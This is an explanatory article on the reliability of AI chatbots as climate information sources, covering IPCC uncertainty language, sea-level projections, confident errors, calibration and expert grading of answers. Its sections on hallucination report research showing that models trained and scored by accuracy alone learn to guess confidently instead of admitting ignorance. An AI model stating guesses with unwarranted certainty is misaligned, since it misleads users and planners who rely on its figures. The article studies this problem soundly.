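# Language models as a source of climate information: reliability requirements and the risk of confident errors

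## Climate assistants, their users and the scientific record they draw on

A climate assistant is any conversational system that people use to ask about climate change. Nearly all now run on a large language model ("model" for short), a system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general chatbots, and research groups and public agencies have built others for climate questions alone. The main standard for judging their answers is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research. Its latest full assessment, the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), came out in parts between 2021 and 2023. A reliable answer gets the facts right, conveys how sure scientists are, relies on real sources that support it, and does not change merely because the user objects.

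About half of US adults use AI chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). It is less clear how many of them ask about the climate. The nearest figure is for questions about science. By 2024, 62% of ChatGPT users in seven countries were using it for such questions, according to a survey cited in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a research review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026).

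### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model processes a huge body of text and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. It is about 0.7 when the probability was one half and about 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. *ClimateGPT* (Thulke, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes climate models trained this way and then put through a second stage, instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests paired with good responses. Without that stage, a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

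A language model answers a user by computing probabilities for the next token, selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning first, in the same way. What a model has learned about sea level is spread through the same internal numbers as its grammar, not stored in a table where it can look up facts. A model working from training alone therefore has no reliable way to trace a sentence back to the page it came from. It also cannot report findings made after its developer finished collecting text.

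Retrieval means finding passages in a chosen collection of documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, and the system can cite them because it records where each one came from. Web search works much the same way but draws on the open web, which adds newer material but also pages of very uneven quality. In both cases the model still composes the answer token by token, so it can misstate a passage or add to it, and it has little to work with if the search misses the right page.

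### General chatbots and purpose-built assistants

General chatbots take questions on any subject and may or may not search before answering. Assistants built for climate questions use a narrower set of sources, narrower training, or both. ChatClimate finds relevant passages in the IPCC's reports and gives them to a general model, which uses them to answer. Thulke and colleagues trained ClimateGPT, a family of models, on 4.2 billion tokens of climate text and prepared it for use with retrieval. Biswas, Chahout and colleagues built the UK Climate Projections chatbot at the University of Exeter and the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. The chatbot, described in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation to Communicate UK Climate Change Information* (2025), answers helpdesk questions from 85 documents in the official archive of UK projections.

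Specialized climate assistants did well in their developers' own tests, but Schäfer and colleagues found little research on whether people use them in practice. For climate questions, most people probably use whichever general chatbot they already have open.

### Two users and their questions

Someone who has heard that the climate has always changed might ask a chatbot whether the current warming is natural. The answer is no. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the 2021 summary of AR6's volume on physical science, call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Their best estimate of human-caused warming from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019 is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The observed warming over the same interval was 1.06°C. The sun and volcanoes together contributed between –0.1°C and +0.1°C.

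A user may rely on the answer to settle an argument, or to decide what to believe and perhaps how to vote. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which US adults used ChatGPT for a similar purpose, judging climate claims. Few people who ask such questions will open an IPCC report to check. If the answer is wrong, it misinforms the user and then anyone they repeat it to.

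A planner in a coastal town asks a different sort of question, such as "What sea-level rise should we build for?" The answer has to include a number, which is used to set the height of a sea wall, then a budget and perhaps a planning rule. People who never saw the conversation come to depend on that number. If it is 30 centimetres too low, the wall may remain too low for decades.

Biswas and colleagues count more than 11,000 registered users of the UK projections portal. National government, environmental regulators, businesses and local councils all use the material. An automated assistant could help because there are too few human experts to advise everyone on their local circumstances. For the same reason, the researchers warn that poor or incorrect information could do harm by making decisions worse.

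### How the IPCC produces its reports

The IPCC divides its assessment of climate change among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or how to limit climate change (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Each group writes its own volume, and a Synthesis Report then brings the volumes together.

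The IPCC's procedure for writing reports is slow by design. According to *Preparing Reports*, experts first draft an outline, which member governments approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the relevant working group choose among the nominees. The authors give priority to peer-reviewed research, but may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. Outside experts comment on a first draft. Experts and governments then both comment on a second draft and on the first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most readers see. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, and the authors publish a written reply to each comment on the two drafts. For AR6, the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments, 78,007 of them on the Working Group I report.

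Governments approve each IPCC Summary for Policymakers line by line, in session with the authors. They "accept" the longer underlying chapters, which means they regard them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced assessment but have not agreed each sentence. An assistant that quotes "the IPCC" may be quoting either kind of text, and at least some users, such as negotiators, would want to know which.

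Reviewing an IPCC assessment requires a fixed body of evidence, so each assessment has a literature cut-off. For AR6, the cut-off for journal acceptance fell roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft. Working Group I's cut-off was originally 30 September 2020, but the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) reported a four-month extension to 31 January 2021. By then, according to the IPCC, the group had more than 14,000 publications to draw on.

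The physical science in AR6 is nearly six years old. In October 2026 governments failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree when the three main reports of its successor, the Seventh Assessment Report, should appear. They settled a 2027 budget on 4 December but postponed the timetable decision until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In the four timetables that Bomzan lists, the earliest date for the first volume is April 2028 and the latest date for the last volume is July 2029.

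The age of a source matters most when an assistant reports quantities that keep changing. AR6 gives the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2019 as 410 parts per million. A chatbot that offered 410 as today's figure would be quoting the IPCC accurately, but the answer would be wrong because the concentration has risen since 2019.

### Scenarios, projections and baselines

Nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit over the rest of the century, so climate scientists work with scenarios. Climate Access defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about factors such as the rate of technological change. Working Group I used five scenarios. A label such as SSP2-4.5 combines the social and economic storyline (SSP2, the second "Shared Socio-economic Pathway") with the approximate extra heating in 2100 (4.5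 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface).

A climate projection uses climate models and other evidence to estimate how the climate will probably respond if emissions follow a given scenario. It becomes a prediction only when someone adds a claim about which scenario the world will follow. AR6's Working Group I did not assess how likely or feasible the individual scenarios are, so its projections are not predictions.

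Allan and colleagues give likely ranges for global average sea level under four of the five scenarios, in metres above the 1995–2014 level.

| Scenario | Emissions | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very low | 0.28–0.55 | 0.37–0.86 |
| SSP1-2.6 | Low | 0.32–0.62 | 0.46–0.99 |
| SSP2-4.5 | Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 | 0.66–1.33 |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |

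A baseline is the period from which a change is measured. AR6 usually measures warming from 1850–1900, which stands in for pre-industrial conditions because it is the earliest period with enough observations worldwide. It measures future sea level from 1995–2014. Changing the baseline changes the figures even though the projected sea level is the same. Measuring from 1900 instead adds 0.16 metres to every sea-level figure in the table, so the range for 2100 under very high emissions goes from 0.63–1.01 metres to 0.79–1.17 metres. The baseline matters even more for temperature. About 0.85°C of warming had already happened between 1850–1900 and 1995–2014, so "two degrees of warming" can mean quite different climates depending on the baseline. An assistant's answer is therefore incomplete if it gives a figure for warming or sea-level rise without the baseline.

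### How the IPCC states its certainty

IPCC authors use fixed terms to say how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales for these terms, and AR6 uses the same scales.

The confidence scale expresses a judgement about how well a finding is supported. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels (very low, low, medium, high or very high). More evidence and more agreement raise the level, but there is no formula, and two author teams could reasonably differ. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. Under the guidance, confidence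 should not be read as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other percentage.

The likelihood scale, by contrast, consists of probabilities. Authors use it when they can estimate the probability of an outcome from statistics, climate models or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
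| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, since anything very likely is also likely, and the guidance treats their edges as fuzzy. "About as likely as not" expresses a probability, so authors should not use it to mean that they do not know.

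A finding can carry both a likelihood and a confidence label. When authors give only a likelihood, the reader should assume that confidence is high or very high; if it is lower, they have to say so. The sea-level ranges in the table above, for example, are "likely" ranges held with medium confidence. "Likely" leaves up to about one chance in three that the true figure falls outside the range, even if the world follows the scenario exactly, and "medium confidence" means that the evidence behind the range is less than solid. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact, as they did with human influence on warming.

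Low confidence describes the state of knowledge, but it is easy to misread as "this probably won't happen". Allan and colleagues write that sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out under very high emissions, and attach low confidence to it because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets break up. Mastrandrea and colleagues still encourage authors to report such outcomes, because risk depends on consequence as well as probability, and an improbable event can matter a great deal to a decision. Researchers have directly tested how well language models reproduce these terms.

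### Why one sentence is seldom enough

Unlike the question about natural warming, most practical climate questions can't be answered in one sentence. In the planner's case, the likely sea level rise by 2100 ranges from 0.28 metres at the bottom of the lowest scenario to 1.01 metres at the top of the highest, and scientific findings don't determine which scenario to plan for.

The sea-level figures are global averages, but sea level at a particular harbour also depends on ocean currents and on whether the land there is rising or sinking. Warming also varies by place. Between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020, the land warmed by 1.59°C and the ocean surface by 0.88°C. Over the next couple of decades, natural variability could cool a particular location for a while without contradicting the global trend.

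The answer also depends on the period. For a sea wall that must last until 2150, the likely range of sea level rise under very high emissions extends to 1.88 metres, nearly twice the upper end for 2100. The period also matters for simpler questions, such as whether the world has passed 1.5°C of warming. AR6 judges this by 20-year averages, so a single year above 1.5°C does not settle it. An assistant could defensibly answer "yes" about last year's temperature and "no" about the long-term average.

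How much sea-level rise a town should plan for depends partly on its priorities. It might accept occasional flooding in a car park but not the same risk to a hospital. It might prefer a low wall now that it can raise later, or a high one that its grandchildren will not have to pay for. The IPCC's reports are meant to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, and according to an explainer in Live Science, they make no recommendations. The planner therefore cannot get a number from AR6 alone. An assistant that replies "build for one metre" has chosen a scenario, a date and a tolerance for flooding on the town's behalf, and the planner cannot disagree with those choices unless the assistant lists them.

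## What a confident error is and why models make them

A confident error is a wrong or materially misleading answer stated with more certainty than the evidence, or the model's own track record, supports. For example, an assistant makes a confident error if a planner asks only how far the sea will rise and it replies, "Sea level will rise one metre by 2100."

An answer is a confident error only if its content is wrong, or misleading enough to change what a reader believes or does, and its certainty is also excessive. Certainty can be excessive because the evidence is weaker than the wording, as when an answer uses "will" for something scientists consider merely possible. It can also be excessive because the model reports solid evidence unreliably. If a model has given wrong figures for a third of the tide gauges in a test, a flat statement about the next gauge is overconfident, even if the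 gauge's data are good. Conversely, a model with a good record can report uncertain findings without adding hedges of its own. For example, it can state flatly that AR6 attaches low confidence to a sea level rise approaching 2 metres.

### The faults in "one metre by 2100"

One metre is not an unreasonable figure. The table compares it with the upper ends of the likely ranges that Allan and colleagues give for 2100, first relative to AR6's usual baseline and then relative to 1900.

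| Emissions | Top of likely range, from 1995–2014 | Top of likely range, from 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.55 m | 0.71 m |
| Low | 0.62 m | 0.78 m |
| Intermediate | 0.76 m | 0.92 m |
| Very high | 1.01 m | 1.17 m |

The reply leaves out the emissions scenario, the condition that distinguishes a projection from a prediction. Relative to 1995–2014, one metre is above the likely range in three of the four scenarios and only just inside it in the fourth.

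It is also falsely precise, giving a single number where AR6 gives a range, and the word "will" overstates the certainty. AR6's likely ranges for sea level run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. So even with very high emissions, the chance of a rise above 1.01 metres is only about one in six in these projections.

The metre of rise also has no stated baseline. A metre above the 1900 level is 0.84 metres above the 1995–2014 average, which is well within the range for very high emissions. Many readers will count from today's level, which is about 8 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average if the sea has kept rising at its 2006–2018 rate of 3.7 millimetres a year.

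The reply omits the worst case, a sea level rise approaching 2 metres, which AR6 does not rule out under very high emissions. The IPCC plots it as a separate dashed curve because confidence in it is too low for a likely range. The reader cannot tell whether the assistant meant one metre as a best estimate, which is too high, or as an upper limit, which is too low.

Finally, the figure is a global average, but a harbour has to be designed for the local rise. Allan and colleagues expect the local rise to be within 20% of the global one along about two-thirds of the world's coastline. If the global rise were one metre, the local rise would be 0.8 to 1.2 metres on those coasts and outside that range on the others. In a few places the land is rising fast enough that the sea may not rise relative to it at all.

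"One metre" may be a good enough answer for a pupil who wants to know whether the sea might rise by centimetres, metres or tens of metres, because it gives the right order of magnitude and no construction depends on it. A harbour engineer needs to know how high the water will come at a particular quay, in a storm, over the life of the structure. According to Allan and colleagues, by 2100 water levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of tide gauge locations. The engineer might spend too much by treating one metre as a forecast, or build too low by treating it as a maximum. Whether an answer is *materially* misleading thus depends on who is asking and why. Even for the pupil, "up to about a metre if emissions are very high, and possibly more" would be a better answer.

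### Other ways an answer can fail

An error stated with doubt gives the reader a reason to check it. Suppose a model writes, "I think the likely range under intermediate emissions reaches about a metre, but please check." This is wrong, since the range stops at 0.76 metres, but a careful engineer would look it up. Doubt is useful only if it varies with the reliability of the answer. A standing notice that chatbots can make mistakes doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

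A fabricated detail is one the model has made up. For example, an assistant might say that the IPCC's 2022 special report on harbours, which does not exist, puts the rise at 1.04 metres. Such details are usually called "hallucinations", a term that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Fabrication concerns where the content came from, whereas a confident error also depends on how the answer presents it. The two usually occur together, because an exact figure with a source sounds like something somebody looked up.

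A model can make a confident error without inventing anything. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists several other kinds of error, including inferential errors, where sound premises lead to an unsound conclusion, and speculation presented as certainty. An example of an inferential error is "The sea is rising 3.7 millimetres a year, so it will rise 35 centimetres by 2100." The premise is roughly what AR6 reports for 2006–2018, but the conclusion assumes a constant rate, and the rate has nearly tripled since the first part of the 20th century. "Antarctic ice will collapse and bring two metres of sea level rise by 2100" presents a low-confidence possibility as a forecast.

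A true statement can also mislead by what it omits. "The highest of the IPCC's likely ranges for sea level rise by 2100 ends at 1.01 metres" is accurate and would pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check, but an engineer could reasonably take 1.01 metres as the maximum possible rise. An answer counts as a confident error if it omits a fact that would change the decision and gives no hint that anything is missing.

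Excessive caution is the opposite failure. The answer "Sea level depends on many factors, and nobody can say what it will do" understates what scientists know, since AR6 calls it virtually certain that the global average will keep rising through this century. It also gives the planner no useful information. An assistant that answered every question this way would make few confident errors, so counting errors is not enough to judge an assistant.

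### Calibration

Judging whether a model overstates its certainty takes many answers. Calibration is the match between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated certainty of 90%, and 71 are right. The gap between its stated certainty and its accuracy is 19 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model that was right 90% of the time would usually get between about 84 and 96 of the answers right.

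The same calculation applies at every level of certainty. A well-calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, and on about 20% of the days for which she forecast 20%. Researchers often average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers, and call the result the expected calibration error. This average can hide a large gap at one level. Suppose the model above also gave 300 answers at 60% certainty and got 186 right, or 62%. The gap at that level is only 2 points, which brings the weighted average down to 6.25 points, but the gap is still 19 points among the answers that readers have most reason to trust.

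A well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. A model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination.

Most answers from language models don't include a percentage showing how likely they are to be right. A reader told that "sea level will rise one metre" has to judge certainty from the tone, which is a poor guide. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports that models often sound equally confident when they are right and when they are completely wrong.

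### How training leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces confident errors to how models first learn and how developers test them.

The argument about learning starts with an ideal case, a collection of training text that contains no mistakes. The model still has to assign probabilities to statements it has never seen, some true and some false. If it assigned high probabilities only to true ones, anyone could use those probabilities to sort true statements from false. Generating true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. In rough form, the researchers prove that

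error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting true from false,

less two corrections. One is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated.

Sorting correct text from incorrect text is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, so models seldom misspell words. People's birthdays follow no pattern. A person's birthday either appeared in the training text or did not, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible. The researchers show that the share of such facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets an approximate minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models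 Must Hallucinate*, but it did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

The theorem covers arbitrary facts. Much of climate science is not arbitrary, but some of the facts a planner needs come close. AR6's headline ranges appear in thousands of documents, while the rate at which one quay is sinking may appear in a single survey. Kalai and colleagues' examples of one-off facts include details from the notes of town meetings. By this reasoning, a model without retrieval should be most reliable on the global figures and least reliable on the local ones that a sea wall depends on.

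Even so, confident errors are not inevitable in a finished assistant. The researchers point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and set to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after the first stage, which reduces falsehoods but can make calibration worse. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers), and matched less closely afterwards.

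Saadat and Nemzer offer a simpler reason for the assertive tone. People rarely write "I don't know" in the text that models learn from, so a model learns to follow a question with an assertion. This plausibly explains the style, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem, because their proof already covers text that contains many of them.

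### Why grading rewards a guess

The other half of the argument is about why later training has not removed the habit. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, and developers who select models by these scores end up with models that guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

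In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

The effect appears in results OpenAI published in 2025 for two of its smaller models, both since superseded. The models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, few of them about climate. The last two rows show the scores recalculated with a penalty for each wrong answer.

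| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | –4 | –51 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | –212 | –651 |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With a penalty of 1 or more per wrong answer, both models score below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. That comparison is a little unfair because neither model had been told that mistakes would be penalized.

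The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models it explains. Measuring that would mean training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. The closest evidence is an experiment in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* paper. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to about 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Right answers fell for the other three models too. A developer judging by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the safeguard, even though it removed about two-thirds of Gemini's wrong answers.

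### A penalty for mistakes

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 – *t*) points.

That penalty makes the threshold the break-even point. A model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

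*p* – (1 – *p*) × *t*/(1 – *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a whole point.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and India's engineering entrance exam has used them. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers change their usual practice with models by stating the penalty openly, so that a model can adjust to it, and by including it in the main tests rather than in a few special ones that developers can ignore.

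In their 2026 experiment, they tested the open version, worded as partial credit for abstaining. All four models declined more questions as the threshold rose, and the safeguard now improved their scores at every penalty, including zero. Without it, all four still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question, even though the instructions explained the scoring.

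The proposal fits exams better than conversations because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold. A harbour engineer does not type "answer only if you are 90% sure", so even an assistant that follows stated thresholds perfectly must work out what the engineer could lose from a wrong answer. The researchers point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than an error about how much weight a lift can carry.

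### When an assistant should answer

The same algebra yields a rule for users. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with getting no answer. Answering is worthwhile on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 – *p*) × *h*, which rearranges to

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*).

This is the exam rule with the penalty set to *h*/*b*, the harm of a mistake divided by the benefit of a right answer. If the pupil loses about as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong figure would cost the harbour nine times what a right one would save, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. Nobody can put exact values on these quantities, but even a rough ratio shows that the two users need different thresholds.

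The rule works only with the true probability that an answer is right, which can differ from the model's stated confidence. For the harbour, the benefits and harms of using the model that was right 71% of the time would appear to balance at its stated confidence of 90%. But if a right answer brings a benefit of 1 and a wrong answer a harm of 9, each of its answers would do an average net harm of 0.29 × 9 – 0.71, or 1.9.

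When a model cannot support a precise answer, it can usually give a less specific one, which is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues say a model should aim for the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold. For example, someone unsure of a birthday can say "sometime in autumn". An assistant that cannot support "one metre" for the engineer's quay can still say that the sea will keep rising, give the global ranges with their scenarios and baseline, and mention that a rise of 2 metres cannot be ruled out. It can also ask where the harbour is and how long the quay must last.

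### What a refusal costs

Both rules score "I don't know" as zero, which assumes that declining to answer does no harm. The strongest reason to doubt this is that people who get no answer sometimes keep looking elsewhere. They may try a less careful chatbot, or a video by someone who thinks sea level is not rising. An assistant that declined half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would lose many users to such sources, and its low error rate would not help those users.

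The rule can take this into account. Suppose a fraction *r* of the people who get no answer turn to another source, which is right with probability *q* and does the same good or harm as the assistant would. Writing *t* for the original threshold, *h*/(*h* + *b*), the new one is

(1 – *r*) × *t* + *r* × *q*.

If the original threshold is 90%, half the disappointed users go elsewhere, and the other source is right 60% of the time, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 75% likely to be right. If all of them went elsewhere, the threshold would fall to 60%.

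The objection is therefore sound, but how much it matters depends on where people go after a refusal. An engineer whose question a chatbot refuses to answer may consult a national climate service or a coastal specialist. If that source is right 98% of the time and half the users reach it, the threshold rises to 94%, and a refusal that tells people where to go is more useful than a fairly good answer. A pupil doing homework late on a Sunday has no specialist to call. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer who wanted real ones would have to track what users did after a refusal.

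An assistant with a lower threshold for answering should still express its uncertainty. If it is 75% likely to be right, it can give its answer and say how doubtful it is, which avoids both a refusal and a confident error. But Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better to withhold the answer. If the number will be used to plan a sea wall, the assistant also has to allow for people who will see it in a planning document, where the warning may have been left out.

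## How experts grade a climate answer

Researchers grade longer answers against several criteria because simply marking them right or wrong would miss some faults. An answer about sea level can have every figure right but leave out the baseline, or include everything in language that planners can't follow. The score depends on the criteria, who applies them, and how closely the graders can check an answer in the time they have.

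### Eight criteria for an answer

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) set out an early scheme for grading answers to climate questions. In September and October 2023, they collected answers from seven models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and Google's PaLM 2. All seven are long out of date, so the scores don't describe current models, but later researchers have adapted the criteria.

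Four criteria concern presentation and four concern knowledge, which the researchers call "epistemological" quality. Each criterion is a statement about the answer, for example that it appropriately conveys uncertainty. Raters mark how far they agree, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Anyone who gives a 1 or a 2 must also identify what is wrong from a list of faults, such as "too vague". The scheme has 30 kinds of fault in all.

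Of the 300 questions, 100 were popular Google searches in the United States, 100 were climate myths from the website Skeptical Science that the researchers rephrased as questions, and 100 were questions GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. The models had to answer in three or four sentences. Three people then rated each answer. The raters came from a pool of 32 people who had a degree involving climate or environmental study and had passed an admission test. To help them, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence critique of the answer for each criterion. For the knowledge criteria, GPT-4 could also quote passages from Wikipedia.

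The table shows GPT-4's average scores in a November 2023 follow-up that used two versions of the prompt. One asked only for an expert answer, and the other also described the criteria.

| Criterion | What raters checked | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Suits a general audience, neither too long nor too short | 4.33 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | Easy to understand | 4.34 | 4.24 |
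| Language | Free of spelling and grammar mistakes | 4.43 | 4.29 |
| Tone | Neutral and unbiased | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Accuracy | Correct, with findings kept in context | 3.77 | 3.92 |
| Specificity | Neither vague nor padded with irrelevant material | 3.29 | 3.46 |
| Completeness | Covers everything the question asks | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| Uncertainty | Conveys how sure the science is | 2.73 | 2.92 |

A score of 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". With the plain prompt, raters therefore found GPT-4's answers easy to understand, but on average leaned towards saying they were incomplete and did not convey uncertainty properly.

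Describing the criteria to GPT-4 raised all four knowledge scores and the score for tone by 0.15 to 0.25 points, but lowered the other three presentation scores by 0.10 to 0.23. Bulian and colleagues see this as a trade-off between knowledge and presentation, which is plausible because qualifications take up space and make sentences harder to read. However, the evidence comes from only this model, which still scored below 3 for completeness and uncertainty when given the criteria.

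In the main study, in the autumn of 2023, raters marked GPT-4's answers as incorrect in only about 4% of ratings, but as lacking detail in 61% and as failing to state uncertainty in 77%. The limit of three or four sentences explains some of these omissions, but the models also wasted the space they had. One model, for example, correctly answered that the world is not heading for an ice age, then discussed heatwaves and rainfall instead of giving evidence about temperature.

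High scores for presentation did not reliably mean high scores on the other criteria. ChatGPT scored highest of the seven models for style, clarity and language, but lowest for uncertainty, at 2.05.

### How much the scores depended on help

GPT-4's scores would have been far better if the raters had not seen the critiques. Bulian and colleagues also had two other groups rate its answers. One group had never seen a critique, and the other had seen critiques in earlier studies but not for these answers.

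| Criterion | Never saw critiques | Saw them in earlier studies | Saw them with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

Completeness fell from 4.32 to 2.61, from covering nearly everything to usually leaving something out. To test whether the critiques exposed real faults, the researchers wrote 30 answers, each with a deliberate flaw. The three raters had relevant degrees, but a majority of them caught the flaw in only 60% of cases without critiques, compared with 77% with them.

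But all 30 answers were flawed, so the test could not show how often a critique persuades raters to mark down a good answer. That risk is real. For example, the answer to a question about how much cows contribute to climate change gave a percentage for livestock emissions. GPT-4's critique was that the answer did not discuss ways to reduce those emissions, although the question was not about reducing them.

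Raters also disagreed with one another. Two raters' accuracy scores for the same GPT-4 answer differed by about one point on average. Such differences largely cancel out over 300 answers, so the averages are good enough to compare models. But a planner who asks a chatbot about a sea wall has to judge a single answer, and Bulian and colleagues advise against using three raters for that.

The ratings also measure something different from whether a source supports the answer. The researchers had people check GPT-4's main statements against Wikipedia passages and found practically no correlation between support from the passages and any of the four knowledge scores. An answer about when the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effects had full support but scored only 1.6 for completeness. Checking the statements in an answer cannot detect what the answer omits.

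### From real questions to marking guides

Several of the same researchers later worked with climate scientists on a harder test, *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025). It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions and marking rules for comparing models. The questions come from people who used the ChatClimate chatbot. Scientists chose about 30 questions for each of six topics, including extreme weather, emissions scenarios and climate finance. They judged 36% of the final set to be answerable from authoritative sources and 35% to need technical sophistication. The remaining 29% concerned matters of active debate.

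Three groups of people took part:

- The *senior scientists* were six academics. Five were climate scientists who had held leading roles in reports by the IPCC or the US National Climate Assessment, and the sixth was a specialist in climate finance.
- The *experts* were 40 active academics, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.
- The *advocates* were 17 people who run workshops explaining IPCC reports to the public. Nine of them had a PhD, though not necessarily in the topics they were asked about.

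Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, first drafted an outline, which an expert or advocate edited. The model then expanded the outline into an answer, and the same person corrected it and added sources and sometimes images. Each question received at least three of these "hybrid" answers, plus one that the model wrote alone using web search and one that merged the others.

Experts and advocates next compared the answers in pairs and explained their choices, producing 8,654 preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, used the answers and preferences to draft a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer must contain and avoid. The senior scientists then corrected the drafts.

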